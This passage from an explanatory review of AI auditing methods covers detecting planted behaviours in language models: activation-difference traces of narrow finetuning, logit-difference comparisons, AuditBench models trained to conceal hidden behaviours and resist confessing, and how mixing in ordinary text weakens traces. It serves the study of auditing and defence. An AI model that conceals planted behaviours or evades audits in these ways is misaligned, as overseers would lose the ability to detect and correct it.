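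The researchers also checked what the tools' scores reflected. In one group of 80 models, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in the logit lens scores, which depended mainly on which fact was being scored. Colour might always score higher than price, whether or not the model used colour. This would be hard to discover in an ordinary model, where nobody knows which facts matter.

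The gains from looking inside the model look smaller next to the last row of the table, which is a vote among many decision trees that fit the ten answers. The vote uses only those answers and the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree, yet it did about as well as gradients. Knowing the rule's form could therefore provide most of the benefit of looking inside. A real auditor wouldn't know the form, and real models may not follow such tidy rules.

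### Traces of narrow training

Language models with planted behaviours may also be easy to audit because researchers usually make them by training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training shifts the model's activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 models, including ones trained on false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or lists of numbers that made the model express a fondness for cats.

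Their method compares the trained model with the original. If **h**ⱼ is the trained model's activation at position *j* in a text and **b**ⱼ is the original's, they averaged

**h**ⱼ − **b**ⱼ

over 10,000 pieces of random web text, for each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it was writing. A model trained on false baking facts produced words such as "culinary" and "masterful". Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

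An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models, after asking at most five questions. Without it, an agent that could ask 50 questions did so for only 39 per cent. Broad training, such as that which turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A method that does very well on planted faults might therefore miss a natural fault that emerged from such training.

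Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. Every training document is about the same subject, so a constant push towards that subject helps the model predict all of them. When they removed the push, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

This suggested mixing ordinary web text into the training as a remedy. One ordinary document for every ten about the planted subject was enough to make the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject but no details. But the mixture also weakened the planted behaviour, most noticeably in a small Llama model, where training implanted the false facts less strongly. Researchers who use this remedy have to check that the behaviour they want to test is still there.

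Mixing in ordinary text doesn't hide the training from every tool. Kocher and colleagues compare outputs instead of activations. For each possible next token *v* after a text *x*, they calculate

ℓ_trained(*v*, *x*) − ℓ_original(*v*, *x*),

where ℓ is the score the model gives the token before converting its scores to probabilities. They note which tokens gain most at each position in a collection of ordinary texts, then count which ones come up most often. A model trained on cake documents might give "cake" a higher score in a sentence about football, even if it would still never write "cake" there.

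This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents for each document about the planted subject. On models with planted biases, a single pass also found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs no access to the models' internals, so a tool's success on narrowly trained models may not be evidence that looking inside them was necessary. However, both methods need the original model. Developers usually have an earlier version of their own model, but an outside auditor may not.

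The traces may help explain why training on documents made AuditBench's models easier to audit. Half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary, which may have diluted the traces. But AuditBench's tools didn't compare a model with its original, and the most successful tool had models continue plain text, as the document-trained models had been trained to do. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that problems that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than behaviours planted by narrow training.

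### How far success has carried over

At least one method that did well on trojans has also found natural faults. SNAFUE was among the better methods on the trojan benchmark, and it found real mistakes in an ordinary classifier, mainly between similar classes. But a poor score doesn't reliably rule a method out. Pictures of inner neurons helped people little or not at all with the trojans, yet researchers had used a form of feature visualisation to design three of the nine attacks that SNAFUE later reproduced. These researchers worked by trial and error on faults they had chosen themselves, which suits a method that produces many hints and few clear answers.

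For language models, neither AuditBench nor *Pando* scores the same tools on faults that nobody planted, so they can't show directly whether a good score carries over to natural faults. AuditBench shows how poorly success can carry over even between different ways of planting the same behaviour. With the plain-text tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the simpler protection against confessing. On models that were trained on conversations and given the tougher protection, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A model with a natural fault could differ from both groups more than they differ from each other, so a high score on one group is weak evidence that a tool would find the fault.
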